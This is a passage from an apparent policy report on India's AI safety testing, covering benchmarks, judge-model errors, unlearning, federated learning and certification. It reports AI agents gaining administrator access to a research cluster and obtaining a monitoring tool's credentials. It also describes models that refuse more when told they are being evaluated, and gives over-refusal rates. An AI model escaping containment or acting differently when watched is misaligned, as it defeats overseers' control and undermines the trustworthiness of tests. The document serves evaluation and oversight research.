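Training spreads what a model learns from each document across billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), which also store everything else it has learned. Machine unlearning, the subject of IIT Jodhpur's project, tries to remove the effect of chosen data without retraining the whole model.

Suppose the lender in Uttar Pradesh had trained its chatbot on a file with the names and debts of 2,000 real borrowers. One common method of unlearning goes as follows, though the team in Jodhpur may well use another:

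1. Engineers put the 2,000 records in a "forget" set and a sample of everything worth keeping, such as loan rules and ordinary Hindi, in a "retain" set.
2. They measure the model's average error on each set, *L*(forget) and *L*(retain).
3. They change the parameters in small steps so as to reduce *L*(retain) − λ × *L*(forget). This pushes the error on the borrowers' records up while it holds the error on everything else down. The number λ sets how hard they push.
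4. They stop when the model does about as badly on the records as a model that never saw them.

If λ is too high, the chatbot also loses knowledge related to the records, such as how to read a loan statement. If λ is too low, it may refuse a direct question about a borrower but reveal her debt when someone rephrases the question. A tester should therefore ask in several ways and several languages, because a model that seems to have forgotten a fact in English may still produce it in Hindi.

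The unlearning method above involves a short period of fine-tuning, meaning extra training of a finished model, although Atlantic Council analyst Ray describes the approach as working without it. Whoever uses the method must be able to change the model's parameters. An Indian team can do that with Sarvam's model if Sarvam agrees, or with any open foreign model. If a foreign model is closed, only the lab can do the unlearning, and an Indian tester can only question the model afterwards to see whether it worked.

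IIT Delhi and three partners are working on privacy during training. According to Ease My Prep, their project uses a federated method, which would let hospitals, for example, train a model together without pooling their patients' records. A central server sends every hospital the same model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records and sends back only the updated parameters. The server averages them, weighting each hospital by its number of records, and sends out the new version for another round.

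For example, suppose three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records send back the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for one parameter. Weighted by number of records, the new value is (0.1 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.5. The records never leave the hospitals, but the smallest hospital, perhaps a rural clinic with quite different patients, gets only a tenth of the weight. The finished model could work well for city patients but badly for rural ones, so a tester should score it separately for each hospital.

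The parameters can also leak private information. An attacker who sees what one hospital sends back can sometimes work out whether a particular patient was in its records. Adding random noise to the values before they leave the hospital makes this harder but reduces the model's accuracy. Because nobody at the centre can inspect the records, a careless or malicious participant can also send back values that spoil the model for everyone. A project that promises "robust" models presumably has to deal with this too.

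### Many campuses or one building

The second call drew more than 400 proposals for five places. Many people are willing to do the work, which is a large part of the case for a hub-and-spoke structure. Language is another part. A central body that wanted two native speakers for each of the 22 languages in the Constitution's official list would have to hire 44 people before hiring any security experts. Universities across the country already employ many such speakers, along with doctors, lawyers and agricultural scientists who can recognise a bad answer in their field. The arrangement is cheap because the universities already pay most of the salaries. It may also be harder for a minister to pressure a dozen campuses than one office in Delhi.

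Some of these advantages are still only potential. No project title names an Indian language. A proposal shows that a group is interested in a subject, but not that it could test a frontier model. Professors who depend on ministry grants also have reasons not to embarrass the ministry, even if they work far away from it.

Grants are slow, too. The Mission opened its second call on 10 December 2024 and announced the winners on 7 October 2025. If a lab offered a new model for testing three weeks before release, a body that worked only through such calls would choose its testers about nine months too late. A central institute with its own staff could start the next day. It could also give the lab a single confidentiality agreement and one contact for problems. If IIIT Delhi's fairness tool passed the lender's model and a ParakhAI audit failed it, the institute could work out why and settle the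 disagreement.

Containment is another reason to keep the most dangerous tests in one place. Ravindran and Joshi write that, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and obtained the credentials for the security tool meant to monitor it. Every campus that tested models with their safeguards off would need a laboratory that could contain such agents.

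But OpenAI was rich and centralised and still failed to contain its agents, so putting the work in one organisation doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. A government institute might struggle to match company salaries for engineers, and lose its best testers to the labs they had been testing. Its staff in Delhi could also write well-worded questions about farm loans without having met a farmer who had one.

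A permanent core of at most a few dozen people would probably work better. They would run the frontier tests, deal with the labs and set common methods, while universities handled languages and particular fields such as health and farming. The January 2025 design allows this, since a hub can have its own testers. Without them the hub would only give out grants, but by the rough estimate above, even twenty testers would cost twice the present budget for the whole strand.

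### The British institute and the international network

Britain chose a central body. In April 2023 its government put an initial £100 million into a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. India's 20.46 crore rupees is less than £2 million, so Britain's initial funding was more than fifty times as large. Higher British salaries explain some of the gap, but even if a British tester cost five times as much as an Indian one, Britain's money would have paid for at least ten times as much testing.

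The British institute reported more than 100 technical staff in 2025. In May 2024 it released Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Later that year, it and its American counterpart published results from their pre-release tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The British institute had no legal power to demand access to those models. This weakens the argument that India must create a regulator before it can test anything, although Britain had already hired people whom the labs thought worth talking to. India could offer the labs other things, notably its languages and one of the largest groups of ChatGPT users in the world.

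India was not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India's lack of an institute does not fully explain its absence, because France took part and announced its own institute only at the end of January 2025, the same week as Vaishnaw's announcement. The network's members test models jointly and compare their methods, which would especially help a country with few full-time testers.

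## Benchmarks for Indian languages and society

On 7 October 2026, Business Standard reported Mayank Vatsa's complaint about the lack of "a single AI safety benchmark". The complaint is striking because a country can produce benchmarks without a working safety institute. A small university group can afford to make one, and anyone can run it on a model whose parameters are public. Whether Vatsa was right depends on what counts as a safety benchmark and what makes one Indian.

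### Safety, skill and three ways of being Indian

A skill benchmark tests whether a model can do something, so a model that declines to answer gets no marks. The best-known is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects. A safety benchmark uses questions that can have harmful answers, so declining is often the correct response. Tests of cultural knowledge are skill benchmarks, because failing to recognise a harvest festival shows a gap in knowledge but harms no one. Sivaram's *Can your AI reason across the Indic language spectrum?* describes one such test, OpenAI's IndQA, which covers 12 languages.

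Safety benchmarks are not always easy to distinguish from other benchmarks. The loan chatbot's flat-rate error is an arithmetic failure, but it is also on ASTRA's list of safety risks. A workable rule is to count a benchmark as a safety benchmark if a low score means that the model gave answers that could hurt somebody.

A benchmark can be Indian in its language, its content or its designers. An American test translated into Tamil is Indian only in its language and will have no questions about caste. An English-language test about caste has Indian content, but it cannot measure how a model treats someone who types in Odia. The designers matter because they decide which answers count as harmful, and because someone has to write new questions once models have learned the old ones.

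Several candidates predate Vatsa's remark. *BharatBBQ* (Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya, 2025) and *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) present tests of social bias, and *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tests for unsafe answers. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), which MeitY produced in July, combines tests of bias, refusals and knowledge. *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) describes a test with pictures that MLCommons, an international industry consortium, was building with Indian partners.

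| Benchmark | What it scores | Languages | Designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BharatBBQ, by Tomar and colleagues | Stereotyped answers about Indian groups | English and seven Indian languages | IIT Bombay |
| INDIC-BIAS, by Nawale and colleagues | Bias and stereotypes by caste, religion, region and tribe | Published examples in English | AI4Bharat, IIT Madras, Indian Institute of Science |
| IndicSafe, by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Unsafe answers and refusals on Indian topics | Twelve South Asian languages | Researchers at Oracle America |
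| *Inspect India Evals* | Bias, refusals, resistance to manipulation, knowledge | English and fifteen Indian languages | MeitY |
| Multimodal benchmark, by MLCommons | Advice that ignores local customs, laws or dangers | Several, including Hindi and Tamil | MLCommons with regional partners |

Vatsa's claim, taken literally, was wrong. Indian universities had published two bias benchmarks by August 2025, and even if he does not count bias as safety, the ministry's set includes tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. His claim would be right if it were limited to dangerous abilities. The ministry's set includes requests for help with cybercrime and drug synthesis, but it scores only whether the model refuses. None of the five measures how much a model could help an attacker if it complied.

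Vatsa also said that none of the "scientific models" use benchmarks developed independently in India. It is unclear which models he meant, but the complaint that Indian benchmarks go unused is probably stronger than the complaint that they do not exist. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) lists the Indian-language tests on which Indian developers report scores, all of which measure knowledge, comprehension, reasoning or users' preferences. But Agarwal and Jain deliberately left out safety, so their survey cannot show that developers never run safety tests.

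### How the two bias benchmarks work

BharatBBQ adapts an American benchmark called BBQ. Each item is a short story about two people from different groups, with a question and three possible answers. An invented example is "A Dalit man and a Brahmin man both took loans. Who missed his repayments?" The story doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is "unknown", and a model that names the Dalit man is relying on a stereotype. A second version adds a sentence that gives the answer, to test whether the model uses the stated facts. The benchmark also includes the reverse question, here "Who repaid on time?"

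The reverse question matters for the scoring. The usual bias score for the vague stories is

(*S* − *N*) / *A*,

where *S* is the number of times the model picks the stereotyped group, *N* the number of times it picks the other group, and *A* the number of vague items. Suppose there are 100 such items, half of them about missed repayments and half about timely ones. A thoroughly prejudiced model blames the Dalit man 50 times and praises the Brahmin man 50 times. Its bias score is (50 − 50) / 100 = 0, which looks perfect.

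Tomar and colleagues therefore added a second score, which is the number of times the model picks the stereotyped group for the negative question or the other group for the positive one, divided by *A*. The prejudiced model now scores (50 + 50) / 100 = 1, the worst possible result.

BharatBBQ uses 307 stereotypes selected from 241 responses to an open questionnaire and from earlier research. Its templates produced 49,108 examples in each of eight languages. The five families of open models tested generally showed more bias in Indian languages than in English, with Bengali and Tamil among the worst, though some models relied heavily on stereotypes in English when the story was vague. The Indian content made a difference even in English. On questions about age, Google's Gemma had a stereotype score of 0.25 on the American test and 0.47 on the English part of BharatBBQ. A Sarvam model showed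 almost no bias on the vague American items but showed bias on the Indian ones, perhaps because its training data included the American test.

INDIC-BIAS covers 85 groups with 20,000 scenario templates. Sociologists and annotators from different communities chose the topics, GPT-4o wrote most of the scenarios, and people checked them. In one task, the model reads about an unresolved incident involving members of two communities and is asked to name the culprit or the hero, which it should decline to do. In another, it chooses the more plausible of two events that differ only in the community involved.

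Nawale and colleagues tested 14 models. When the event was a crime, the models picked Dalits in nearly 70 per cent of the pairings that included them and Brahmins in fewer than 35 per cent, where unbiased guessing would pick each about half the time. Across all the tasks, models linked a group with its stereotype more than half the time, against a chance rate of one third. GPT-4o declined 90 per cent of the negative caste comparisons in the plausibility task, while the cheaper GPT-4o mini declined 0.6 per cent. A good result for a developer's best model therefore gives a lender very little information about a chatbot that runs on the cheaper one.

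BharatBBQ can compare languages, but its team ran it mostly on small models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. INDIC-BIAS includes larger commercial models but does not show whether they behave worse in Hindi. INDIC-BIAS also leaves out combined identities, such as Dalit Christians.

### Inspect India Evals, step by step

The ministry's team built its benchmark on the British institute's Inspect software so that other laboratories could rerun it. It has six modules.

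| Module | What the model faces | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual MMLU | Translated exam questions from 29 subjects, in 16 languages | Skill |
| BharatBBQ | Vague and clear stories about social groups | Safety |
| DPI Safety | Questions about Aadhaar, UPI, digital loans and Bhashini, the government's translation service; the model should answer some and refuse others | Safety |
| Multilingual Safety | 50 harmful requests, each in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali | Safety |
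| Jailbreak Resistance | Conversations of three turns that try to talk the model into helping, in seven languages | Safety |
| Cultural Knowledge | 300 open questions on the constitution, health, history, farming and state government | Knowledge |

A run goes as follows:

1. The software sends a question to the model, without instructions beyond those in the module.
2. A simple program looks for an obvious result, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer or a stock phrase of refusal.
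3. If the result is unclear, a second model acts as judge. This is Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that runs on the team's own machines. For the cultural questions it checks the answer against four listed criteria and gives a score between 0 and 1.
4. The software averages the scores in each module. A separate function then averages four modules (exam questions, bias, harmful requests and DPI Safety) into an "India Fairness Index".

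The two layers save money because the judge reads only the difficult answers. They also deal with answers that put the letter inside a longer phrase, which the team found in over 40 per cent of Indian-language answers from conversational and reasoning models. Keywords can mislead, though, because an answer that opens with "I cannot help with that" and then describes the fraud could pass as a refusal before any judge reads it.

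The team tested five open models, in versions compressed to fit on one chip. These are their scores in per cent:

| Module | Sarvam-M 24B | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 32B | DeepSeek-R1 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual MMLU | 46.2 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 80.6 | 26.2 |
| BharatBBQ | 60 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| DPI Safety | 100 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Multilingual Safety | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
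| Jailbreak Resistance | 80 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Cultural Knowledge | 60 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| India Fairness Index | 76.6 | 83.1 | 57.5 | 65.2 | 51.6 |

Most of these scores are very weak evidence, because each one outside the exam module is based on five answers. All five models have a perfect score on harmful requests, but *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sarvam-M refused about 80 per cent of 199 other harmful prompts in Hindi. A model with that refusal rate would still score five out of five about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

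The ministry's team compared the best and worst models in five of the modules. Only the gap in DPI Safety, where the best model scored five out of five and the worst scored one, was statistically significant, and only barely (*p* = 0.048), with no correction for multiple comparisons. The DPI Safety score also combines two opposite failures, helping fraudsters and refusing harmless requests such as explaining Aadhaar to a pensioner. The published results do not show which of these mistakes DeepSeek made.

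DeepSeek's large lead on the exam questions is suspicious too. The other models' averages fit five questions in each of 16 languages, or 80 answers. DeepSeek's results include 66.7 per cent in Assamese and 50 per cent in Hindi, which are impossible with five answers. Its average of 80.6 per cent matches 25 correct answers out of 31, and its scores for the separate languages also fit that count. The scorer may have dropped the other 49 answers, perhaps because it could not find a letter in them. If those answers counted as wrong, DeepSeek would score 31 per cent, about the same as Qwen, and drop from third to fourth on the index.

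The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, is another weak point. It is also one of the five models under test, so it may have marked some of its own answers. It scored barely above chance on the four-option exam questions and got none of the five Tamil ones right. A judge needs to understand Tamil to recognise a refusal in that language, though it does not need subject knowledge such as chemistry.

The paper also shows signs of haste. Its abstract gives both leading models 80 per cent on the index, which matches neither figure in the results. It reports 200 harmful prompts, although 50 prompts in each of five languages make 250. All twelve categories in the description of the bias module's data files also appear in an earlier benchmark from IIT Bombay, which the reference list omits. Both are called BharatBBQ, so a "BharatBBQ score" could come from either.

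The team calls the run a pilot and recommends at least 50 samples per task and a second judge or human checks. The data and code are public, so a university could rerun the test with these changes fairly cheaply. The module on digital public services is worth keeping because the other benchmarks have nothing like it. For now, a lender can use the questions but should not rely on the ranking.

### Unsafe answers and refusals

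Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's team wrote 500 prompts in English about matters such as caste, religion, health rumours and politics, including 125 harmless ones. Native speakers translated the prompts into 12 languages, and ten models gave 60,000 answers. GPT-4o classified 50.5 per cent of the answers as safe, 18.7 per cent as unsafe, 18.4 per cent as refusals and 12.4 per cent as ambiguous.

The rate of unsafe answers ranged from 1 per cent for xAI's Grok-3 to 50 per cent for a small Qwen model, with Claude Sonnet 4 at about 3 per cent and GPT-4o mini at 21 per cent. Their developers have all released newer models since. Overcaution was also a problem, with a Mistral model refusing 61.6 per cent of the harmless prompts in Punjabi.

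The main finding is that a model's answers to the same prompt got the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8 per cent of the time. This figure makes the answers seem less consistent than they are. If the answer in each language independently had an 84 per cent chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match for only about 12 per cent of prompts.

Some of the disagreement also comes from the labels. A clear and appropriate refusal counts as safe, but refusals also have their own label, so the judge could mark the same good refusal "safe" in Hindi and "refusal" in Odia. In a check of 400 answers, the judge's error rates were 8.25 per cent for missed harm and 3.8 per cent for false alarms. If it makes such errors at random, even a perfectly consistent model would get twelve matching labels for only about 22 per cent of prompts. The large differences between models are probably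 real despite these problems, but the 12.8 per cent figure is poor evidence of how much safety changes with language.

Garg and colleagues, mostly at the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in Pilani, asked whether models behave better when they know that they are being tested. They used 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in English and five Indian languages, and ran four open models. Sometimes the prompt followed only a plain sentence telling the model that it was a helpful assistant. In other runs a note added that this was a formal safety evaluation and that the testers would record unsafe responses as failures. These are the average refusal rates for harmful prompts, worked out from the results for each model:

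| Language | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| English | 78% | 88% |
| Hindi | 79% | 90% |
| Bengali | 76% | 92% |
| Tamil | 70% | 86% |
| Telugu | 75% | 88% |
| Kannada | 75% | 91% |

Tamil was eight points behind English without the note and two to three points behind with it, so a tester who announces the test could miss most of the difference. The note also raised refusals of harmless prompts in Indian languages from 6.9 to 11.3 per cent.

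However, a note threatening to record failures is more or less an instruction to be careful, and ordinary tests don't include such a note. The experiment shows that models respond to being told about a test, but leaves open whether they notice an unannounced one. A milder comparison partly addresses this objection. Two other notes both said that someone was logging the answers, and adding to one of them that an AI safety team would review the answers raised refusals by 4.6 points.

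### A worked example: 95 per cent in English, 80 per cent in Hindi

In a hypothetical test, a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful prompts in English and 80 per cent in Hindi. The tester then needs to work out how sure they can be that the 15-point gap is real.

With 200 prompts per language, the model has refused 190 in English and 160 in Hindi. The standard error of the difference, treating the two sets as independent, is

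√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 200) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of about 6.3 points, so the real gap probably lies between 9 and 21 points. With 20 prompts per language the same percentages would give a range from about −5 to 35, and the tester could not rule out that Hindi was safer.

If the Hindi prompts are translations of the English ones, the tester can compare them pair by pair. Say the model refuses 155 prompts in both languages, 35 only in English, 5 only in Hindi and 5 in neither. The gap comes entirely from the 40 prompts where the results differ, and their 35 to 5 split would be very hard to explain by chance. Pairing also shrinks the margin of error on the gap a little, to 5.8 points.

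All of this assumes that the judge labels every answer correctly. Suppose the model refuses 190 prompts in each language, and the judge labels every English answer correctly but mislabels 30 polite Hindi refusals as help. It would then report 190 refusals in English and 160 in Hindi, a gap caused entirely by its own errors.

The opposite error can hide a gap. If the model refuses 160 prompts in Hindi and helps with 40, but the judge mistakes 30 of those 40 answers for refusals, the judge will count 190 refusals. The measured refusal rate will then be 95 per cent in both languages, and a lender would approve a chatbot that gives Hindi speakers harmful help four times as often as English speakers.

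More prompts would not fix either error, but checking the judge would. If *r* is the true refusal rate, *s* the share of real refusals that the judge recognises and *f* the share of helpful answers that it mistakes for refusals, the judge reports

*m* = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*.

If native speakers find that *s* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.10 in Hindi, the reported 80 per cent corresponds to a true rate of (0.80 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or about 82 per cent. If the English judge makes no errors, the gap is then 13 points instead of 15. The speakers should read extra answers that the judge marked as helpful, since a random sample of 100 answers would include only about 20 of them.

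Garg and colleagues found an error of this kind in Telugu. A native speaker reviewed 320 of the judge's labels and rejected 68, all of them responses that the judge had labelled refusals but the reviewer considered help. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 errors, so the error rate may be lower elsewhere, but the Telugu refusal rates in the table above are probably too high. In Hindi, the reviewer agreed with 95.6 per cent of the labels. The four models showed no average gap between English and Hindi, though Qwen3-32B refused 81 per cent of harmful prompts in English and 64 per cent in Kannada.

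### Translating prompts or writing them afresh

Mistranslation can create a false gap between a model's English and Hindi results. If "How do I pick a lock?" becomes a Hindi question about how to choose a lock, the model is right to recommend one, but the test counts its answer as a failure. If 20 of the 200 Hindi prompts in the invented example had become harmless in translation and the model had answered all 20, it would have refused 160 of the 180 harmful ones, or 89 per cent.

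The studies checked their translations in different ways. For BharatBBQ, a program translated each item into the Indian language and back into English. The team kept the translation if the two English versions were similar enough, and otherwise had a speaker check and correct it. This catches lost meaning but not stilted language, because an unnatural Odia sentence can still translate back accurately. Two speakers per language also read a sample and rated it highly. For IndicSafe, reviewers checked 720 of the 6,000 translations and replaced 28. At that rate, about 200 of the unchecked translations would also need replacing. Garg and colleagues used Claude Opus to translate their harmful prompts. It refused to translate one into Hindi, so they dropped that prompt from every language.

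Much of this work relies on AI4Bharat, a research group with close ties to IIT Madras. Garg and colleagues took both their harmful and harmless prompts from its collection. Its translation program, IndicTrans2, produced the harmless prompts and the BharatBBQ translations. Sharing these resources saves small teams months of work, but if IndicTrans2 handles some Tamil construction badly, two apparently separate studies may contain the same mistake.

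Prompts can instead be written in an Indian language from the start. For the first full version of MLCommons' AILuminate safety benchmark, Tattle (2024), an Indian technology group, brought together experts who were native or fluent Hindi speakers. Over two months of online sessions, they discussed the hazards and wrote prompts about them in Hindi. Prompts written this way can include slang, local scams and insults that no English original would contain. But they have no English equivalents, so a tester cannot compare the two languages prompt by prompt. A good benchmark probably needs both translated prompts and prompts written in the language.

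MLCommons' newer project adds pictures to the prompts. A user might photograph an unfamiliar bottle in a shop and ask whether it is safe to drink, and the right answer depends on whether it holds a local drink, a concentrated syrup or cleaning fluid. Partners in each region write the prompts and decide what counts as a suitable answer. By March 2026 the project had more than 7,000 prompts from four places, with Hindi and Tamil translations for India. MLCommons planned a first release to researchers that summer.

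MLCommons's Indian partners are the Center for Responsible AI at IIT Madras and Microsoft Research India. MLCommons also lists South Korea's AI safety institute and a Singapore government body as partners, but no Indian public testing body. This is a missed opportunity, because by joining, the IndiaAI Safety Institute could learn how others test without access to any lab's secrets.

### Who checks the scores

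A benchmark helps a buyer only if someone other than the model's developer has run it. Agarwal and Jain, who work at the authority that runs Aadhaar, examined how far such independent testing is possible for Indian models. In August 2026 they collected published scores in eight areas of ability and rated each area from 0 to 2 on several criteria, without rerunning any tests.

Indian languages, where one would expect India to be strongest, received the top rating for the number of Indian developers and tests involved, but zero for a shared standard and zero for independent verification. Sarvam AI reported IndiVibe results for both of its large models but MILU results only for the smaller one. Krutrim, another Indian developer, used BharatBench, and BharatGen used its own, longer list of tests. A buyer could not tell from these scores which model understands Marathi best. The IndicParam benchmark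 covers BharatGen's model but has authors from BharatGen, so it is not an outside check on that model.

Agarwal and Jain found no published scores in the areas they surveyed for ten of the twelve developers that the IndiaAI Mission had selected by February 2026. No Indian model had a published result on any of the four cybersecurity benchmarks they reviewed, the part of their survey most closely related to dangerous abilities. They rightly warn that missing scores do not prove the models are weak, since some models were unfinished and some developers may have kept their results private.

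Agarwal and Jain propose that publicly funded developers be required to report scores on a set list of benchmarks, along with the exact test conditions, and that outsiders repeat at least some of the tests. Their list covers ability, but the Mission could easily add safety, starting with BharatBBQ and a properly sized run of the ministry's own modules. It should keep some of the questions secret, because developers can train on anything public. The Sarvam model's near-perfect result on the American bias test may be due to such training, which can happen by accident.

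## Technical standards, certification and industry codes

By August 2026, the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS), the national standards body, had published 32 standards on AI. Most define terms or give organisations guidance on how to run their AI work, and few specify what a tester should measure. When Agarwal and Jain rated the testing of Indian models that month, they gave Indian-language tests zero for having a shared standard.

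A management standard covers how an organisation runs its AI work, while a product standard specifies how to test a particular system, and sometimes what result counts as a pass. An industry code is a list of promises that companies or their trade associations write for themselves, usually with no outside assessor.

### How a certified lender can have a bad chatbot

The main management standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct faults. The organisation must also define how it will check its AI systems, but it chooses the tests and pass marks.

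Suppose the lender in Uttar Pradesh applies for a certificate. Its risk register lists wrong loan advice from the chatbot, and to address this, a loan officer reads 50 chats a month and signs a form. The auditor finds the register and twelve signed forms, and the lender gets the certificate because it follows its stated procedure. But if one chat in 200 compares a flat rate with a reducing-balance rate, the officer sees such a chat about once every four months, and may not check the calculation. A product test would ask the chatbot to make 200 of these comparisons, and might find that it picks the more expensive loan in 70 of them.

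A good auditor might ask why 50 chats are enough, and the standard gives grounds to insist on an answer. But the auditor's job is to examine the lender's management, so the certificate doesn't show that anyone outside the lender has tested the chatbot.

Certification of foreign labs has the same limit. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and in 2026 it disclosed the break-ins by its own models. The break-ins do not make the certificate wrong, because it covered how the company manages AI and did not guarantee that a model would stay inside its test environment.

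Official wording can encourage buyers to expect more from a management standard than it can deliver. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria for Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026), from the Indian board that approves certifiers, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as supporting organisations by "ensuring security, safety, fairness, transparency" and quality in their AI systems, though the standard can only make these qualities more likely.

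Product standards exist abroad. The IEEE, an international engineers' association, has a standard that sets out fairness measures, how to calculate them and test cases (IEEE, 2025). The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has published a framework for assessing foundation models. According to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, it covers performance on different tasks, resistance to errors and attacks, and safety in practical use.

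### The Bureau's AI committee

The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) handles AI through a committee called LITD 30, the Indian counterpart of the international committee that writes the ISO/IEC standards on AI. Experts from 73 countries take part in the international work. Only members represented on LITD 30 may contribute to it for India (BIS, 2025), which gives them some influence over standards that India later adopts.

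The Bureau of Indian Standards' membership list for its Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30, has 43 entries. Kavita Bhatia of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) chairs the committee. Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services, Intel and the software industry association nasscom are members, and Google India is a special invitee. Ravindran is an alternate member for IIT Madras.

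The list's own breakdown includes no consumer groups or regulators, and no member represents borrowers. Neither the RBI nor the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), which wrote India's fairness standard, is on the list. The Indian Council of Agricultural Research does have a seat.

India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 quickly. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) reports that the committee decided in May 2024 to finalise a text identical to the international one. In July, Reena Garg (2024), head of the Bureau's electronics and IT department, asked for approval to adopt it. Using an identical text saves years of drafting and lets Indian exporters show foreign customers a certificate they recognise, but it also means the Indian standard adds nothing about caste or Indian languages.

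The same is true of the rest of the collection. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Program of Work* (2026), dated 25 May, lists 32 published standards, all with ISO/IEC numbers. The Bureau classes nine as terminology, one as a system standard and twelve as "others", and leaves ten unclassified. It classes none as methods of test, product standards or safety standards. This slightly understates the coverage of testing, because one standard deals with assessing how well a model classifies things and another with checking the robustness of neural networks. Neither sets the number of loan questions the lender's chatbot must get right.

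The programme also lists 33 standards as "under development", but all of them are at the printing stage. Their titles match those of the published standards, apart from one extra entry for an earlier edition. LITD 30 had no drafts at any earlier stage in May, so it had no Indian-written AI standard in preparation.

India has continued to adopt international standards through official notifications. *New BIS norms for AI, finance, infra* (Kumar, 2025) reported twelve new standards in December 2025 and called those on AI the most significant. A notification of 25 February 2026 covered cloud computing, data centres and ethical considerations in the design of AI, according to *India notifies standards for cloud computing, data centres and AI ethics* (2026).

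### Who may certify

Companies called certification bodies audit firms against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue the certificates. An accreditation body confirms the competence, impartiality and procedures of these bodies, as Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* explains. In India, the accreditation body is the National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), part of a council that government and industry set up together.

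Under the criteria of April 2026, a certifier must follow the general international rules for auditing management systems and a newer set written for AI, ISO/IEC 42006:2025. It has to:

- define what its staff must know about AI, the relevant law and the client's technology;
- sort clients into technical areas by AI risk, complexity and type of business;
- work out the number of audit days according to whether the client produces, provides or uses AI.

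NABCB gives the example of a specialised cancer model, which requires different knowledge from a generic model. By the same reasoning, the lender's auditor should know something about loans. An auditor who does is more likely to ask how the chatbot compares interest rates.

Indian accreditation is also recognised abroad. APAC's *Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA) Certificate* (2025), from the Asia-Pacific association of accreditation bodies, covers NABCB's work on AI management systems from 12 August 2025. Indian firms can also buy certificates from companies accredited elsewhere. The British standards body BSI offers ISO/IEC 42001 certification on its India page and holds American, British and Dutch accreditations for this work. Bureau Veritas has an Italian accreditation.

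It is unclear how many Indian firms hold such certificates. NABCB's criteria and the Bureau's programme give no count, and a full count would have to combine the registers of Indian and foreign certifiers. The price is also uncertain. Prabha's *ISO 42001 Certification* gives a range of 3 to 15 lakh rupees, and 90 to 180 working days from the first review to the certificate, but it is a vendor's guide and so a weak source.

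A buyer should first check the scope printed on the certificate, because a lender could have its HR software certified but not its chatbot.

### The fairness standard, step by step

TEC, the technical arm of the Department of Telecommunications, has written a standard for testing the fairness of AI systems. TEC began consulting on it in February 2022, and Indian Bureaucracy's *TEC initiates fairness assessment of AI/ Machine Learning Systems* (2022) described a plan for voluntary assessments, with TEC as a neutral government certifier. A draft followed in December 2022, and TEC issued the final standard, TEC 57050:2023, on 7 July 2023, according to OpenGov Asia (2024).

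Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, explain how it works. The first two work at TEC. Applied to a model that approves or rejects loans, the process would go like this:

1. Risk assessment. The lender fills in a questionnaire about where bias could enter: through old inequalities in the data, through design choices, or through new conditions after release. The answers put the system at high, medium or low risk.
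2. Choice of measures. The lender picks fairness measures that suit the use, and sets a threshold for each. It might decide that approval rates for two groups may differ by at most five percentage points.
3. Testing. The tester runs the model in different scenarios and compares the results by sex, age or other protected attributes, both before and after release.
4. Rating. The tester combines the measures into a Bias Index for each attribute, and the indices into one Fairness Score for the system. A score near 1 means little measured bias.

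The standard focuses on data in tables and supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It therefore suits a loan-approval model that reads columns of incomes and debts, but not the lender's chatbot, which produces free text. Agarwal and colleagues propose extending it to images, text and language models, for instance by swapping "he" and "she" in test prompts and comparing the answers. The Indian think tank ORF notes that most AI audits already change attributes such as gender in this way, but that the field lacks a common method.

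### Working the numbers: 60 approvals against 42

Suppose the loan-approval model accepts 60 of 100 applicants from towns and 42 of 100 from villages. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, and the difference is 18 percentage points. A widely used American rule of thumb from employment law treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, so this result is a reason to examine the model further.

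The first check is whether chance could explain the gap. With 100 applicants in each group, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, and the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.93. The gap is probably real, but the lender can't be confident that the ratio is below 0.80. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same rates, the range would narrow to about 0.64 to 0.76.

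Even an exact ratio of 0.70 does not show whether the model treats good borrowers differently. The following two invented cases have identical approval rates.

| Case and group | Would repay | Of these, approved | Would default but approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
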